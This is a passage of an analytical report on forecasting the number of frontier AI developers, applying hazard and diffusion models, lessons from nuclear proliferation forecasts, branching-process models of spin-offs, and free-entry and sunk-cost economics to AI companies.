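The error can be large. In an invented example that leaves out imitation, 40 organisations might reach some level. Five are well prepared and have a hazard rate of 0.30 a year, and the other 35 have a rate of 0.01, so the average is about 0.046.

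| | Expected arrivals in 5 years | Expected arrivals in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the average rate | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Each organisation has its own rate | 5.6 | 8.1 |

Both versions start with 1.85 arrivals a year. With separate rates, the prepared organisations soon reach the frontier and only slower ones remain, so the total levels off even though nothing in the industry has changed. A forecaster who fitted a single rate to the early years would predict almost twice as many arrivals over the decade as the version with separate rates produces.

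A more general hazard model gives each organisation its own rate:

hazard rate of organisation i = baseline rate × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x values describe the organisation, such as its budget or number of chips, and the b values measure how strongly each one affects the rate. Organisations that never reach the level still help to estimate the model, because every year without success is evidence of a low rate. Some marketing research uses part of this approach. For example, Langrené and colleagues describe a version in which p and q differ between countries according to national characteristics. Research on nuclear weapons makes the fullest use of such models for a small group of possible adopters.

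### How forecasts of nuclear proliferation turned out

According to Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*, President Kennedy said that month that there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of four" by 1970 unless efforts to stop their spread succeeded. He expected 15 or 20 by 1975. A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study listing eight countries that might acquire the weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many more to follow, because the cost of a weapons programme might fall by a factor of two to five.

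By 1975 there were at most seven nuclear powers, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, and India, which had tested one device. Of McNamara's eight countries, only China and Israel had weapons by 1973. India and South Africa built theirs later, and the other four never did. Pakistan and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons today, were not among the eight.

The study's mistake is similar to that of a forecast based only on training costs. Sweden and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but decided not to, so the number of states able to build them was a poor estimate of the number that would. Kennedy's figures, though, were a warning about what would happen without agreements to prevent it. A partial test ban followed within months and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nobody knows how many nuclear powers there would have been without them.

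Simply extending the past rate of acquisition would have given a better forecast in the short run. Four states had acquired nuclear weapons in the 18 years to 1963, and continuing at that rate gives between six and seven by 1975. The same rate gives about 14 by 2006, when North Korea carried out its first test and became the ninth current nuclear power. Although this calculation is made in hindsight, it shows that a predictor is useful only if it is more accurate than a simple average rate.

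### Which states built nuclear weapons?

Later researchers tried to explain why some states sought nuclear weapons and others didn't. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way published one of the first large statistical studies in 2004. They recorded which states reached each of three stages (exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one) and when. They used hazard models, which estimate how a state's characteristics change its chance of reaching the next stage, and a second method that estimates the probability that a state is in each category.

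Proliferation was strongly associated with a state's level of economic development and external threats. It was also associated with lacking a great power's security guarantee and having weak ties to the world economy. Two equally wealthy states could therefore have very different rates of proliferation if one had a dangerous rival and the other a protective ally.

Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, instead use two stages, having a weapons programme and possessing weapons, and treat the first as a practical precondition for the second. In the accompanying 2007 article, technological capability and security concerns helped to explain which states started programmes. Security concerns, economic capability and domestic politics helped to explain which ones possessed weapons. States that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty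 were less likely to start a programme, perhaps because the treaty restrained them or because states with no interest in weapons were more willing to sign.

Modelling the stages separately would be useful for AI. An organisation may explore the idea of a frontier model, commit money and chips to it, and then train one. Far more organisations have reached the early stages than the last, so a statistical model of all three stages could be fitted to more events. It would also distinguish organisations that never tried from those that tried and failed, which a list of successful developers can't do. Collecting the data would be harder, because companies announce plans they later drop and keep others secret.

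The same equation could include government policy. Gartzke and Kroenig argue that nuclear postures and policies affect whether weapons spread, in addition to conditions inside each state. The closest equivalent for AI is probably export controls on chips, which would lower the hazard rate for Chinese developers but not for others.

### Did the explanations predict anything?

An association in past data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Predicting Proliferation* (Kaplow and Gartzke, 2016) notes that earlier statistical studies had mostly tried to explain the spread of nuclear weapons rather than predict it. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell, 2016) tests the proposed explanations and finds that only a minority explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions.

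Solingen and Malnight (2023) describe his methods in their reply in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*. He started with 31 variables from earlier studies. He used extreme bounds analysis, which estimates a variable's effect alongside different combinations of the others to see whether the effect persists. He also used cross-validation, which fits a model to some of the cases and tests its predictions on the rest, and random forests, which combine many decision trees and can find relationships that a simple equation would miss. Overall, predictions for cases outside the fitted data were poor, and the published models did little better than an extremely simple one.

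This is not very surprising, because there are so few nuclear states. There were more explanations than cases, so several could fit the past equally well and still give different forecasts. Solingen and Malnight point out that the rows in a data set with one row for each state in each year are not independent. Forty years of Swedish restraint, for example, are closer to one observation than to forty, so such a data set contains less evidence than its size suggests.

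Solingen and Malnight accept most of Bell's criticism but blame some of the failure on bad measurements. Many studies used trade as a share of the economy to measure whether a government favoured integration with the world. South Korea's President Park adopted an outward-looking policy in 1964, when the country still traded very little, so this measure would have missed his decision. They think the political strength of groups that favour economic openness is a better predictor, and none of the 31 variables measured it. Bell himself warned that a weak correlation doesn't prove a factor has no influence.

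This objection matters for AI because intentions are also hard to measure. A hazard model based on chips and money would have given Google a very high rate in 2020. It would not have accounted for Google's lack of conviction, which made the company slow to respond to GPT-3.

The effect of each factor may also change over time. Bell criticised models that assume these effects stay constant, and Kaplow has since studied how the drivers of proliferation have changed. For AI, the effects would probably change much faster, given how quickly the leading developers have become secretive about their methods.

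Work on forecasting has continued despite these results. Kaplow and Gartzke used statistical learning to build a model designed for prediction from the start. Researchers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, built a network of linked probabilities that combines technical factors, such as the availability of fissile material, with political ones, such as leadership and national identity. But Arms Control Wonk (2011), a nuclear policy blog, noted that proliferation had been rare and far below projections, and doubted that specialists needed academic theory to know where to look for the next case.

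That last point is persuasive for AI too, at least over a year or two, because anyone who follows the industry can name most of the organisations likely to reach the frontier next. With 12 developers at GPT-4's level, a statistical model could reliably estimate the effects of perhaps one or two characteristics. It would be more sensible to list 30 or 40 candidates, use judgement to give each a hazard rate, and add up the resulting probabilities. The total would still be a guess, but readers could see which organisations it depends on and check the forecast for each one.

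### How well do these models suit AI?

The most obvious difference from an ordinary consumer market, where the Bass model can use data on thousands or millions of purchases, is the small number of developers. Random variation is much larger in a group of 12, and a single merger reduces the total by about 8%.

A moving threshold causes a deeper problem because F, the cumulative share of adopters in the Bass model, can only rise. That suits a count of organisations that have ever matched GPT-4. But developers can drop off a list of those within a year of the leader, and no choice of p, q and m can reproduce those departures.

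Extensions of the Bass model handle parts of this. Langrené and colleagues describe one for successive generations of a product, in which buyers gradually move from the old generation to the new one. Each new level of capability could count as a generation. But a customer moves to a new generation by buying it, whereas a developer has to compete again to reach the new level, at a higher cost.

Another extension subtracts adopters who stop:

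dn/dt = (m − n)(p + q × n/m) − μn

Here μ is the rate at which current adopters drop out. With the earlier invented inputs (m = 40, p = 0.02, q = 0.5), the total settles at about 32 instead of 40 when the dropout rate is 10% a year, and at about 18 when it is 30%. Developers that drop out return to the pool of possible adopters, so the equation allows for a developer like Meta, which fell behind and came back. Including dropout also makes forecasting harder, because a low total could result from a low ceiling or a high dropout rate, which have very different implications for competition and regulation.

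The Bass model probably fits worst in its treatment of rivalry. It assumes that every new adopter makes the next more likely, which is reasonable for telephones or word of mouth. A new frontier developer provides evidence and trains staff who may leave to join others, but it also buys chips and takes customers that a later entrant would need. If this rivalry lowers everyone's hazard rate by cF, the total becomes p + (q − c)F, and only the difference between q and c can be estimated from counts of developers. An estimate from years when chips were easy to rent could be badly wrong once the leaders have bought most of the supply. Researchers have added competition between two brands to the Bass model, but that version describes rivals selling to the same customers, not the entry of new producers.

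The logistic and Bass curves are therefore acceptable for roughly describing how many developers reach a fixed threshold, provided the ceiling comes from other evidence, but they are unsuitable for counting developers near a moving frontier. A hazard model suits both tasks better because it can include chip supply, competition, and a second equation for developers leaving the frontier. However, nobody appears to have fitted one to AI developers, and the nuclear studies give little reason to expect precise forecasts from it.

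### When diffusion ends in boom and bust

All the S-shaped curves above assume that growth slows smoothly as it nears a ceiling. Roman and Bertolotti propose a model in which it may instead overshoot and collapse. It describes a network of related technologies, not a population of developers. In their main example there are ten technologies, each with links to five others on average.

In Roman and Bertolotti's model, demand for each technology grows along a logistic curve, and the curve's ceiling rises when neighbouring technologies do well. Better chips, for example, might enlarge the market for language models. Sales attract investment, investment increases supply, and supply uses up demand, which takes time to recover.

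For one technology with a constant ceiling, the market settles down if the investment parameter, which measures how strongly sales attract investment, is below 0.005, while at higher values supply and demand rise and fall in regular cycles. Connecting the technologies makes the market less stable. With the investment parameter at 0.001, the network is steady if the parameter for diffusion between technologies is also 0.001. If diffusion is five times stronger, the network goes through irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually falls to zero.

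In that unstable state, two simulations with almost identical starting points soon diverge. Even with the right equations and nearly perfect data, a forecaster could therefore be unable to predict the size of the market far ahead. If the number of developers depended on the size of the market, it would be unpredictable that far ahead too.

The evidence that AI behaves this way is weak. Roman and Bertolotti chose their parameters to illustrate typical behaviour and did not calibrate them to any real industry. They compare the busts with trading in non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership whose market boomed around 2021), but only by the general shape of the curves. They argue that heavy investment could lead to another AI winter, a period when funding and interest in AI fall sharply, as happened in the 1980s.

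Turning this into a forecast of the number of developers would require an extra equation for how many organisations enter during a boom and how many survive the bust. The number of developers might fall less than spending if companies with other income keep training models through the downturn, or more if most developers depend on investors who withdraw at the same time.

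## Can the founding of new AI companies be forecast as a branching process?

The Bass model and its relatives assume a pool of existing organisations that might reach the frontier. Anthropic was not in that pool in the summer of 2020, because its founders still worked at OpenAI. A branching process, in which each member of a population produces a random number of new members, can represent this kind of entry. Biologists use branching processes to study how family lines grow or die out.

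Nobody appears to have fitted a branching process to AI developers. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) borrow a different idea from biology, the splitting of one species into several. They argue that governments and industries value different things in an AI system, so different systems will suit them best. They apply the idea to systems rather than to the number of developers, and leave the calibration to future work.

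### Growth or extinction

In the simplest version, every company lasts for one generation, leaves k successors with probability p_k, and then disappears. If the mean number of successors, m, is below 1, the population eventually dies out. If m is above 1, the population grows on average by a factor of m each generation, but it can still die out by chance while it is small.

Let q be the probability that the line of one company eventually dies out. That happens only if the lines of all its successors die out too, which has probability q^k if there are k of them. Therefore

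q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

and the answer is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events, with a mean of 1.5, the equation becomes q = e^(1.5(q − 1)). Its solution is about 0.42. A company would have a 42% chance of leaving no line of descendants, even though the average line grows by half each generation.

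The value of q depends on both the mean and how unequally the successors are divided. All three distributions in the table have a mean of 1.5.

| Number of successors | One line dies out | Six separate lines all die out |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 42% | 0.5% |
| Geometric (40% of companies have none, and each further successor is 60% as likely) | 67% | 9% |
| One company in ten has 15, the rest have none | 94% | 68% |

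### Adding exits and outsiders

Real companies usually survive the founding of their successors. OpenAI carried on after Anthropic's founders left. A birth-death process allows for this by giving each company a rate of producing new ones and a separate rate of leaving. AI also needs a term for outsiders, since established firms such as Alibaba can reach the frontier without descending from another frontier developer, and so could a state. The expected number of frontier developers, n, then changes at the rate

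dn/dt = (b × s − d) × n + a

Here b is the number of companies that each developer's former staff start per year, s is the fraction of those companies that reach the frontier, d is the rate at which each developer leaves, and a is the number of outsiders that arrive per year.

As an illustration with invented inputs, take six frontier developers that each produce 0.5 new companies a year, a tenth of which reach the frontier. Each developer leaves at a rate of 0.1 a year, and outsiders add 0.3 a year. The three new companies founded each year supply 0.3 frontier developers, outsiders supply another 0.3, and 0.6 leave, so the expected number stays at six. If three tenths of the new companies reach the frontier, arrivals exceed departures and the expected number after t years is

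n = 12 × e^(0.05t) − 6

which is about 9.4 after five years.

Before leaving, a developer produces an average of b × s / d successors that reach the frontier, which is 0.5 in the first version and 1.5 in the second. If outsiders stopped coming, the whole population would eventually disappear in the first version. In the second, the number of successors has the geometric distribution in the table above, so there would be a 9% chance of all six lines dying out.

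The actual number would vary a good deal around these averages.

| Fraction of new companies that reach the frontier | Expected number after five years | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Three tenths | 9.4 | 3.8 |

Eight developers after five years would be unsurprising in either version. Over a much longer period, the number of developers in the first version is between 2 and 12 about 89% of the time, although the expected number stays at six.

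Recent turnover near the frontier has been much faster than in this example. Between May 2025 and May 2026, three newcomers replaced three of the nine developers that were within a year of the leader, and none of the newcomers was founded by a group that had left one of the nine. A model with no branching, in which a third of the developers drop out each year and three outsiders arrive, would also stay at nine. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the number of developers how much branching matters, and has to trace where each company came from.

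### Spin-offs in older industries

Economists have done this tracing for several older industries. In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, Klepper (2009) followed American car makers from 1895 and integrated circuit makers from 1965. He classed a company as a spin-off if a founder had worked for another company in the same industry. Of the 714 firms that began making cars by 1925, 142 were spin-offs and 224 came from other lines of business, most often carriages, bicycles or engines. The other 348 were start-ups whose founders had no experience in the car industry or those other lines of business.

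That is only 0.2 spin-offs per car maker. A branching process with that mean and no entrants from outside would soon die out, but the number of car makers rose to 272 by 1909 because four fifths of the entrants came from outside. Other industries had similar proportions. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) reports that spin-offs were 26% of the 153 entrants into disk drives and about 15% of the 465 laser makers whose origins could be traced.

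A few parent companies produced a large share of the spin-offs. Only 96 car makers had any spin-offs between 1899 and 1924, and 68 of those had just one. Olds Motor Works, the industry's first great firm, had seven. Of the 91 semiconductor spin-offs Klepper traced, 24 came from Fairchild, a pioneer of the integrated circuit whose former staff founded Intel and AMD. A forecast that assumes every developer produces spin-offs at the same rate would miss the possibility that one company produces most of the next generation.

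The car-making spin-offs also had a yearly exit rate 34% lower than that of start-ups without relevant experience, and firms from other industries did about as well as the spin-offs. The nine spin-offs that came from a leading car maker and entered at the largest sizes had an exit rate 87% lower, other things being equal. Klepper explains this by assuming that there are two kinds of company, one more competent than the other, and that only the more competent kind produces competent spin-offs. Applying this assumption to AI would mean using a higher value of s for companies spun off from the leading developers than for those spun off from laggards.

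The laser industry supports only part of this account. Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, found that laser spin-offs inherited knowledge from their parent firms that shaped what they did when they started. But Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, reported that lasers were an exception to the rule that better firms have better spin-offs.

Klepper and Thompson report that in cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms, a company's birth rate rose until it was about 14 years old and then tended to fall. If AI followed the same pattern, OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, would not yet have reached their peak birth rates. Birth rates in the industries they studied were also higher around the time of a takeover, particularly by a firm from another industry. In semiconductors, they were also higher after a company appointed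 a chief executive from outside.

The explanation that Klepper and Thompson favour is disagreement. Several laser and car companies began when a parent declined to pursue an employee's idea. In their model, a company tries to choose the best strategy without knowing what it is, and loses value in proportion to the square of its error. Managers learn from partial evidence and discuss it, but some fail to recognise that a colleague is better informed, so differences persist. A manager whose preferred strategy differs from the company's by Δ leaves when

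Δ² ≥ k

where k is the cost of starting a new company. To take invented numbers, if k is 9, people leave only over a difference of at least 3. If generous investors reduce k to 4, a difference of 2 is enough. The birth rate in the branching process would then rise during an investment boom even if people disagreed no more than before, and fall again when funding dried up.

### From Google to OpenAI to the companies of 2025–2026

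The lineage of AI companies is similarly concentrated. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps about 60 prominent people and the roughly 40 organisations they connect, with OpenAI at the centre. OpenAI drew heavily on Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Ilya Sutskever left the group to co-found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in 2016.

Between December 2020 and February 2021, Amodei and other senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan attribute the split to disagreement over OpenAI's approach to safety, which fits Klepper and Thompson's account. Later departures followed a fight over control. OpenAI's board removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned five days later. Sutskever, who had voted to remove him, left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced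 Altman, left the same year and founded Thinking Machines with several people who had led the later stages of training GPT-4o.

Anthropic reached the frontier by matching GPT-4 about three years after its founders left OpenAI. The newer companies have raised a lot of money but have not come close to the frontier. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, an article by the forecasting company FutureSearch, assesses six of them. The scores in the table are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in autumn 2026, when the fifth-best model scored 54.

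| Company | Founder and previous employer | Founded | Money raised | Best released model | Forecast date of first frontier model (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Google DeepMind | March 2024 | $4.6 billion | Beam 1.0, score 30 | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | June 2024 | $8 billion | None | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
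| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, OpenAI | February 2025 | Over $2 billion | Inkling models, score 25–26 | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Google DeepMind | Late 2025 | $1.1 billion | None | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | Late 2025 | $1 billion | None | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Google | August 2026 | First round not closed | None | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |

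The amounts are FutureSearch's own estimates. Its figure for Safe Superintelligence is more than double the one in most press coverage, because it includes a $5 billion investment by Nvidia in July 2026.

None of the six is known to have trained a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to judge because it deliberately releases nothing. FutureSearch notes that a rumoured August 2026 launch never happened, but an unreleased model would still count.

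Six failures so far would be weak evidence about s even if all six companies had had enough time. All six would fail 53% of the time if each had a one-tenth chance of reaching the frontier, and 12% of the time if each had a three-tenths chance, so six failures don't rule out either version of the illustration. Several of the companies are also barely a year old. Fast success is possible, since xAI announced Grok 3 less than two years after Musk founded it in March 2023, but Anthropic's three years may be more typical. The differential equation above lets new companies reach the frontier immediately, so a forecast based on it would rise too soon after a wave of foundings.

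To be at the frontier in FutureSearch's own forecasts, a company that releases models must have one of the top five on a recognised index. Such indexes rank models, so one developer can hold several of those places. A company that releases nothing qualifies if reporting and expert assessment credibly put its model in that class. More developers are within a year of the leader, so a new company could join that group well before it met FutureSearch's standard. Even on this stricter standard, the percentiles imply that an expected 0.7 to 2.6 of the six companies will succeed by the end of 2029.

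Beyond these six, Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab*, an article by an investor in several such companies, counts more than 40 new research-led companies that have raised $40 billion in about three years. That is about 13 foundings a year, compared with three in the illustration. To supply the same 0.3 frontier developers a year, only about one in 44 would have to succeed. Many of the 40 are not trying to match the leading general-purpose models, so including them raises b and lowers s. The expected number depends only on the product of b and s, so the forecaster does not need to define a new AI company precisely, as long as both use the same definition.

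Radical Ventures identifies DeepMind as the largest source of founders, with over 40, more than the other three frontier developers it considers combined. Founders also come from universities, and some of these have never worked in industry. A model that counted only people leaving OpenAI would therefore miss many of the new founders.

### The Metaculus forecast

The only public forecast of new arrivals from this source is the Metaculus question on how many new AI labs will become leading labs before 2030 and within two years of their founding. The question opened in May 2024, and the table gives its forecast on three dates. The June 2026 figures appeared beside another Metaculus question, *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*. The last column illustrates what the probabilities would be if new companies reached the frontier independently at a steady rate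 of 0.3 a year from May 2024 to the end of 2029. This is the rate in the version where the expected number of developers stays at six.

| New leading labs | 6 March 2025 (14 forecasters) | 2 November 2025 (24 forecasters) | 5 June 2026 (41 forecasters) | Steady 0.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 43.8% | 48.9% | 49.8% | 50% |
| 2 or 3 | 37.9% | 36.4% | 32.9% | 41% |
| 4 or 5 | 11.5% | 10.5% | 11.9% | 8% |
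| 6 or more | 6.8% | 4.1% | 5.4% | 1% |

The close agreement in the first row is luck, because the rate of 0.3 is invented. In the last row, Metaculus forecasters gave six or more new leading labs five times the probability that the steady process gives. They may have been unsure of the rate, or may have expected successes to come in groups, which independent arrivals rarely do.

The forecast hardly changed between November 2025 and June 2026, although investors put billions of dollars into new companies during that time. Forecasters evidently didn't take the funding alone as a sign that more of these companies would lead within two years. But the forecast had only 41 participants, so small changes in it mean little.

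FutureSearch's dates suggest a lower number. Reflection AI and Safe Superintelligence have passed their second anniversaries without a known frontier model. For each of the other four, FutureSearch puts the chance of having one by its second anniversary below 10%, so the expected number of successes among the four is less than 0.4. Metaculus, however, gave about even odds to two or more new leading labs. Part of the gap could come from other companies, such as xAI or Chinese start-ups, and from a looser meaning of "leading", such as the rule that accepts runs at 1% of the record. If "leading" means close to the best, the Metaculus forecast looks too high.

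### Do new companies succeed or fail independently?

The simple branching process assumes that each new company succeeds or fails independently of the others. This is clearly false for AI companies, and the error matters most for the extremes of the forecast. In an invented example, ten new companies each have an independent 10% chance of reaching the frontier. In an alternative with the same average, there is a 20% chance that conditions favour newcomers, in which case each company has a 50% chance of success, and otherwise none succeeds.

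| | Independent chances | Shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number that reach the frontier | 1 | 1 |
| None reaches it | 35% | 80% |
| Four or more reach it | 1% | 17% |

A forecaster who knew only the average would give the same central estimate in both cases, but someone planning for the number of companies a regulator might have to supervise would prepare for very different worst cases.

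A slowdown in large language model progress would give several new AI companies more time to catch up at once, and might make it easier for them to raise money. FutureSearch argues that investors in these companies are in effect betting on such a slowdown, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic would reach far more advanced AI first. But the companies would not all benefit equally, since they are trying different approaches. Radical Ventures describes AMI Labs as building models that predict the next state of an environment, and Ineffable Intelligence as relying on reinforcement learning in simulators. A breakthrough in one approach might not help companies committed to another.

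Funding links them more directly. Investors cite OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can reach the frontier, so one success raises the birth rate for every company, and a conspicuous failure could lower it. Venture funding for model developers outside the frontier labs was below $1 billion a quarter until early 2024. It rose sharply from about the time Safe Superintelligence raised its first $1 billion, and Radical Ventures reports that it was doubling every two quarters in 2026.

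The companies also depend on the same suppliers, some of which compete with them. Nvidia has invested in Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence and has agreed to supply Thinking Machines with at least a gigawatt of chips from early 2027. Google backs Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop, rents computing power to Thinking Machines, and also trains its own frontier models. Reflection AI rents its chips from SpaceX, which owns xAI, for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. A policy change at one of these suppliers could set back several companies at once.

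When chips are scarce, one company's success can instead lower the others' chances, because the capacity it secures is unavailable to them. Radical Ventures considers guaranteed multi-year access to computing power a tighter constraint than money. FutureSearch's median forecasts for the end of 2028 total about 1.7 gigawatts across the six companies, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards ten. If 1.7 gigawatts is enough for only one or two serious attempts at the frontier, the 17% chance of four or more successes in the example is too high, even when conditions favour newcomers.

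Staff are scarce too, and a new company can weaken the one its founders left. Klepper and Thompson review a study of Silicon Valley law firms, which found that firms were more likely to fail after a spin-off than comparable firms without one. The founders of Thinking Machines had run important parts of OpenAI's training. People also often return to the companies they left. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI and returned in August 2024 under a deal between the companies. Radical Ventures' base case for the new companies is that a larger firm takes over their staff and technology. A branching process that includes only births and exits would count such a company as a failure, even if its researchers helped the buyer reach the frontier.

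The car industry offers some evidence that nearby companies affect each other. Detroit firms produced spin-offs at about 2.8 times the rate of firms elsewhere, even after Klepper allowed for their quality, which he had expected to account for the difference. Being close to other car makers may have made a new company easier to start or more profitable. Either explanation conflicts with the assumption that each company produces spin-offs independently of the others. Today's AI companies are probably at least as closely linked, since they share investors and suppliers.

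A simulation could allow for this by drawing one success rate for each simulated future and applying it to all the new companies in that future. It could then limit the number of successes to what the chip supply would support. The variation in success rate between futures would be difficult to estimate, because this is the first wave of billion-dollar AI start-ups and most of its outcomes are still unknown.

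## How many frontier developers can the market support?

Models of entry describe how developers reach the frontier, but not whether customers spend enough to keep them all there. Industrial economists estimate how many firms a market can sustain by comparing the profit a firm could earn from that spending with the cost of staying in the market.

### The free-entry equation

Suppose customers spend a total of S on AI services whatever the price, and N identical developers each decide how much to sell. Economists call this Cournot competition. An extra sale brings in the price, but it also lowers the price of everything else the developer sells. When total spending is fixed, that loss is a fraction of the price equal to the developer's own market share. Each developer stops expanding when the rest of the price only just covers the cost of serving one more customer, so its margin equals its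 market share, 1/N. Its total sales are S/N, which makes its profit before fixed costs

(S/N) × (1/N) = S/N²

From this profit the developer has to pay a fixed cost F, which is the same however many customers it serves. For an AI developer, F is mainly research and training. New developers enter as long as they can cover F, so entry stops when S/N² = F, or

N = √(S / F)

The table uses invented inputs.

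| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Developers N | Sales per developer | Margin before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 10% |
| 400 | 16 | 5 | 80 | 20% |

In the first row, a sixth developer would reduce each developer's profit before fixed costs to 100/36, or about 2.8, which is less than the fixed cost of 4. A market four times as large supports only twice as many developers, because each entrant takes sales from the others and lowers their margins. If the fixed cost also quadruples, the number of developers doesn't change. Supporting 20 developers would require a market 400 times as large as each developer's fixed cost.

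S and F must cover the same period, which for a frontier model is the time until a better one replaces it. Suppose customers spend $20 billion a year and each model costs $1 billion. If a model sells for two years, S is $40 billion and the market supports six developers. If it sells for six months, S is $10 billion and the market supports three. By shortening the time a model sells, fast followers can reduce the number of developers that can afford to lead.

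The market also supports fewer developers when they compete harder on price. If they sell identical services and always undercut each other, which economists call Bertrand competition, two developers are enough to push the price down to the cost of serving customers. Neither can then recover its fixed cost, and only one survives. If developers instead avoid undercutting and keep a 50% margin, the market in the first row supports 12, so the same S and F could support anywhere from 1 to 12 developers.

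### Why a growing market may not admit more firms

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains when the number of firms stops rising with the size of the market. A sunk cost is spending that a firm can't recover if it leaves. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) restates Sutton's argument. According to the paper, the free-entry equation predicts steady growth in the number of firms only if the sunk cost is exogenous, meaning that technology sets it, as when every producer needs a plant of a certain size. A sunk cost is endogenous if firms choose how much to spend, for example on research or advertising that attracts customers from rivals.

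In a small market, spending more than the minimum on quality isn't profitable. Once the market passes a critical size, a firm that outspends its rivals wins enough extra sales to cover the expense, and the rivals have to respond. Sunk costs then rise with the size of the market, and revenue that could have supported new entrants goes toward competition between existing firms.

Ford and Stern illustrate this with invented inputs. Entry costs 101 at a basic quality of 1, and the cost of further improvement rises with the square of quality. The table below applies Sutton's equations to those inputs, and it includes fractions of a firm because the equations treat N as continuous.

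| Market size | Firms if the sunk cost stays at 101 | Firms if they compete on quality | Quality in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

With quality competition, the number of firms peaks at about 3.2 just after the market size passes 1,000, then falls slowly towards 2.6 as the market keeps growing. In the last row, each firm's sunk cost is about 14 times the basic entry cost. Customers still gain as the market grows from 1,000 to 10,000, because quality triples while the price rises by about 9%.

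AI fits the assumptions fairly well, since a developer can almost always spend more on training and a better model attracts customers. If S grows by a factor g each year and the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor c, the free-entry number changes by a factor of √(g/c). Suppose sales triple each year. If frontier costs double each year, which is the low end of the estimates for training costs, the free-entry number grows 22% a year. If they grow by a factor of 3.5, the high end, it shrinks 7% a year.

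Studies of other industries give Sutton's theory some support. Using data from Chile, Román (2010), in *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, found that larger markets were less concentrated in the types of retailing where he expected little competition through sunk costs. In supermarkets, where he expected heavier advertising, concentration didn't vary with market size and stayed well above zero.

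*Market Structure* (Sutton 2007) reviews 15 years of research based on Sutton's method, which economists call the bounds approach. The theory predicts a minimum level of concentration rather than an exact one. A few leaders must keep a substantial share of a large market, but dozens of small producers can divide the rest. For AI, the theory would limit the number of developers close to the leader but would not help much in forecasting how many ever match GPT-4.

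Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were higher relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. A firm that has already paid for its plant may as well keep using it, and an AI developer with its own data centre could likewise go on selling an old model for years. But it has to pay for new models to stay near the frontier, so this effect probably keeps more lagging developers in the market than leading ones.

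### Shakeouts in older industries

The free-entry equation describes how many producers a market settles at, but the number often overshoots that level first. In a 1982 study, Michael Gort and Steven Klepper followed 46 new products, including zippers, penicillin and television sets. They divided each market's history into five stages by net entry, the number of firms that enter minus the number that leave.

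| Stage | Number of producers |
|---|---|
| 1 | A few at most |
| 2 | Rises quickly |
| 3 | Stays roughly level near its peak |
| 4 | Falls, in what economists call a shakeout |
| 5 | Settles at a lower level |

One explanation for why the number of firms in a market rises and then falls is that outsiders at first have useful knowledge that existing firms lack, which makes entry attractive. As existing firms learn more from experience, entry slows and less efficient firms leave.

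*Evolutionary trends of industry variables* (Agarwal, 1998) tested the pattern again with directory listings up to 1991. It covered 31 markets from the same pool of products, plus contact lenses and video cassette recorders. In 25 of the 33 markets, the number of producers fitted a curve that rises and then falls. In 26, the number had a distinct peak, which came at a median market age of 25 years. Electric shavers peaked after 5 years and outboard motors after 53. The other seven markets, including ball-point pens, had not peaked by the end of the data.

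*Entry, Exit, and Shakeouts in the United States in New Manufactured Products* (Klepper and Miller, 1995) describes a decline of 50% or more in the number of firms as common. American car making peaked at about 270 firms in 1909. By 1927 there were 44 (Ebert, 2023, *Number of U.S. Automakers Falls to Forty-Four*), a fall of 84% in 18 years, and only three domestic firms eventually survived (Open University, *Live fast, die young*). Demand had not collapsed, as output rose from about 2.3 million vehicles in 1920 to over 5 million in 1929 (EBSCO, *American automobile industry in the 1920s*).

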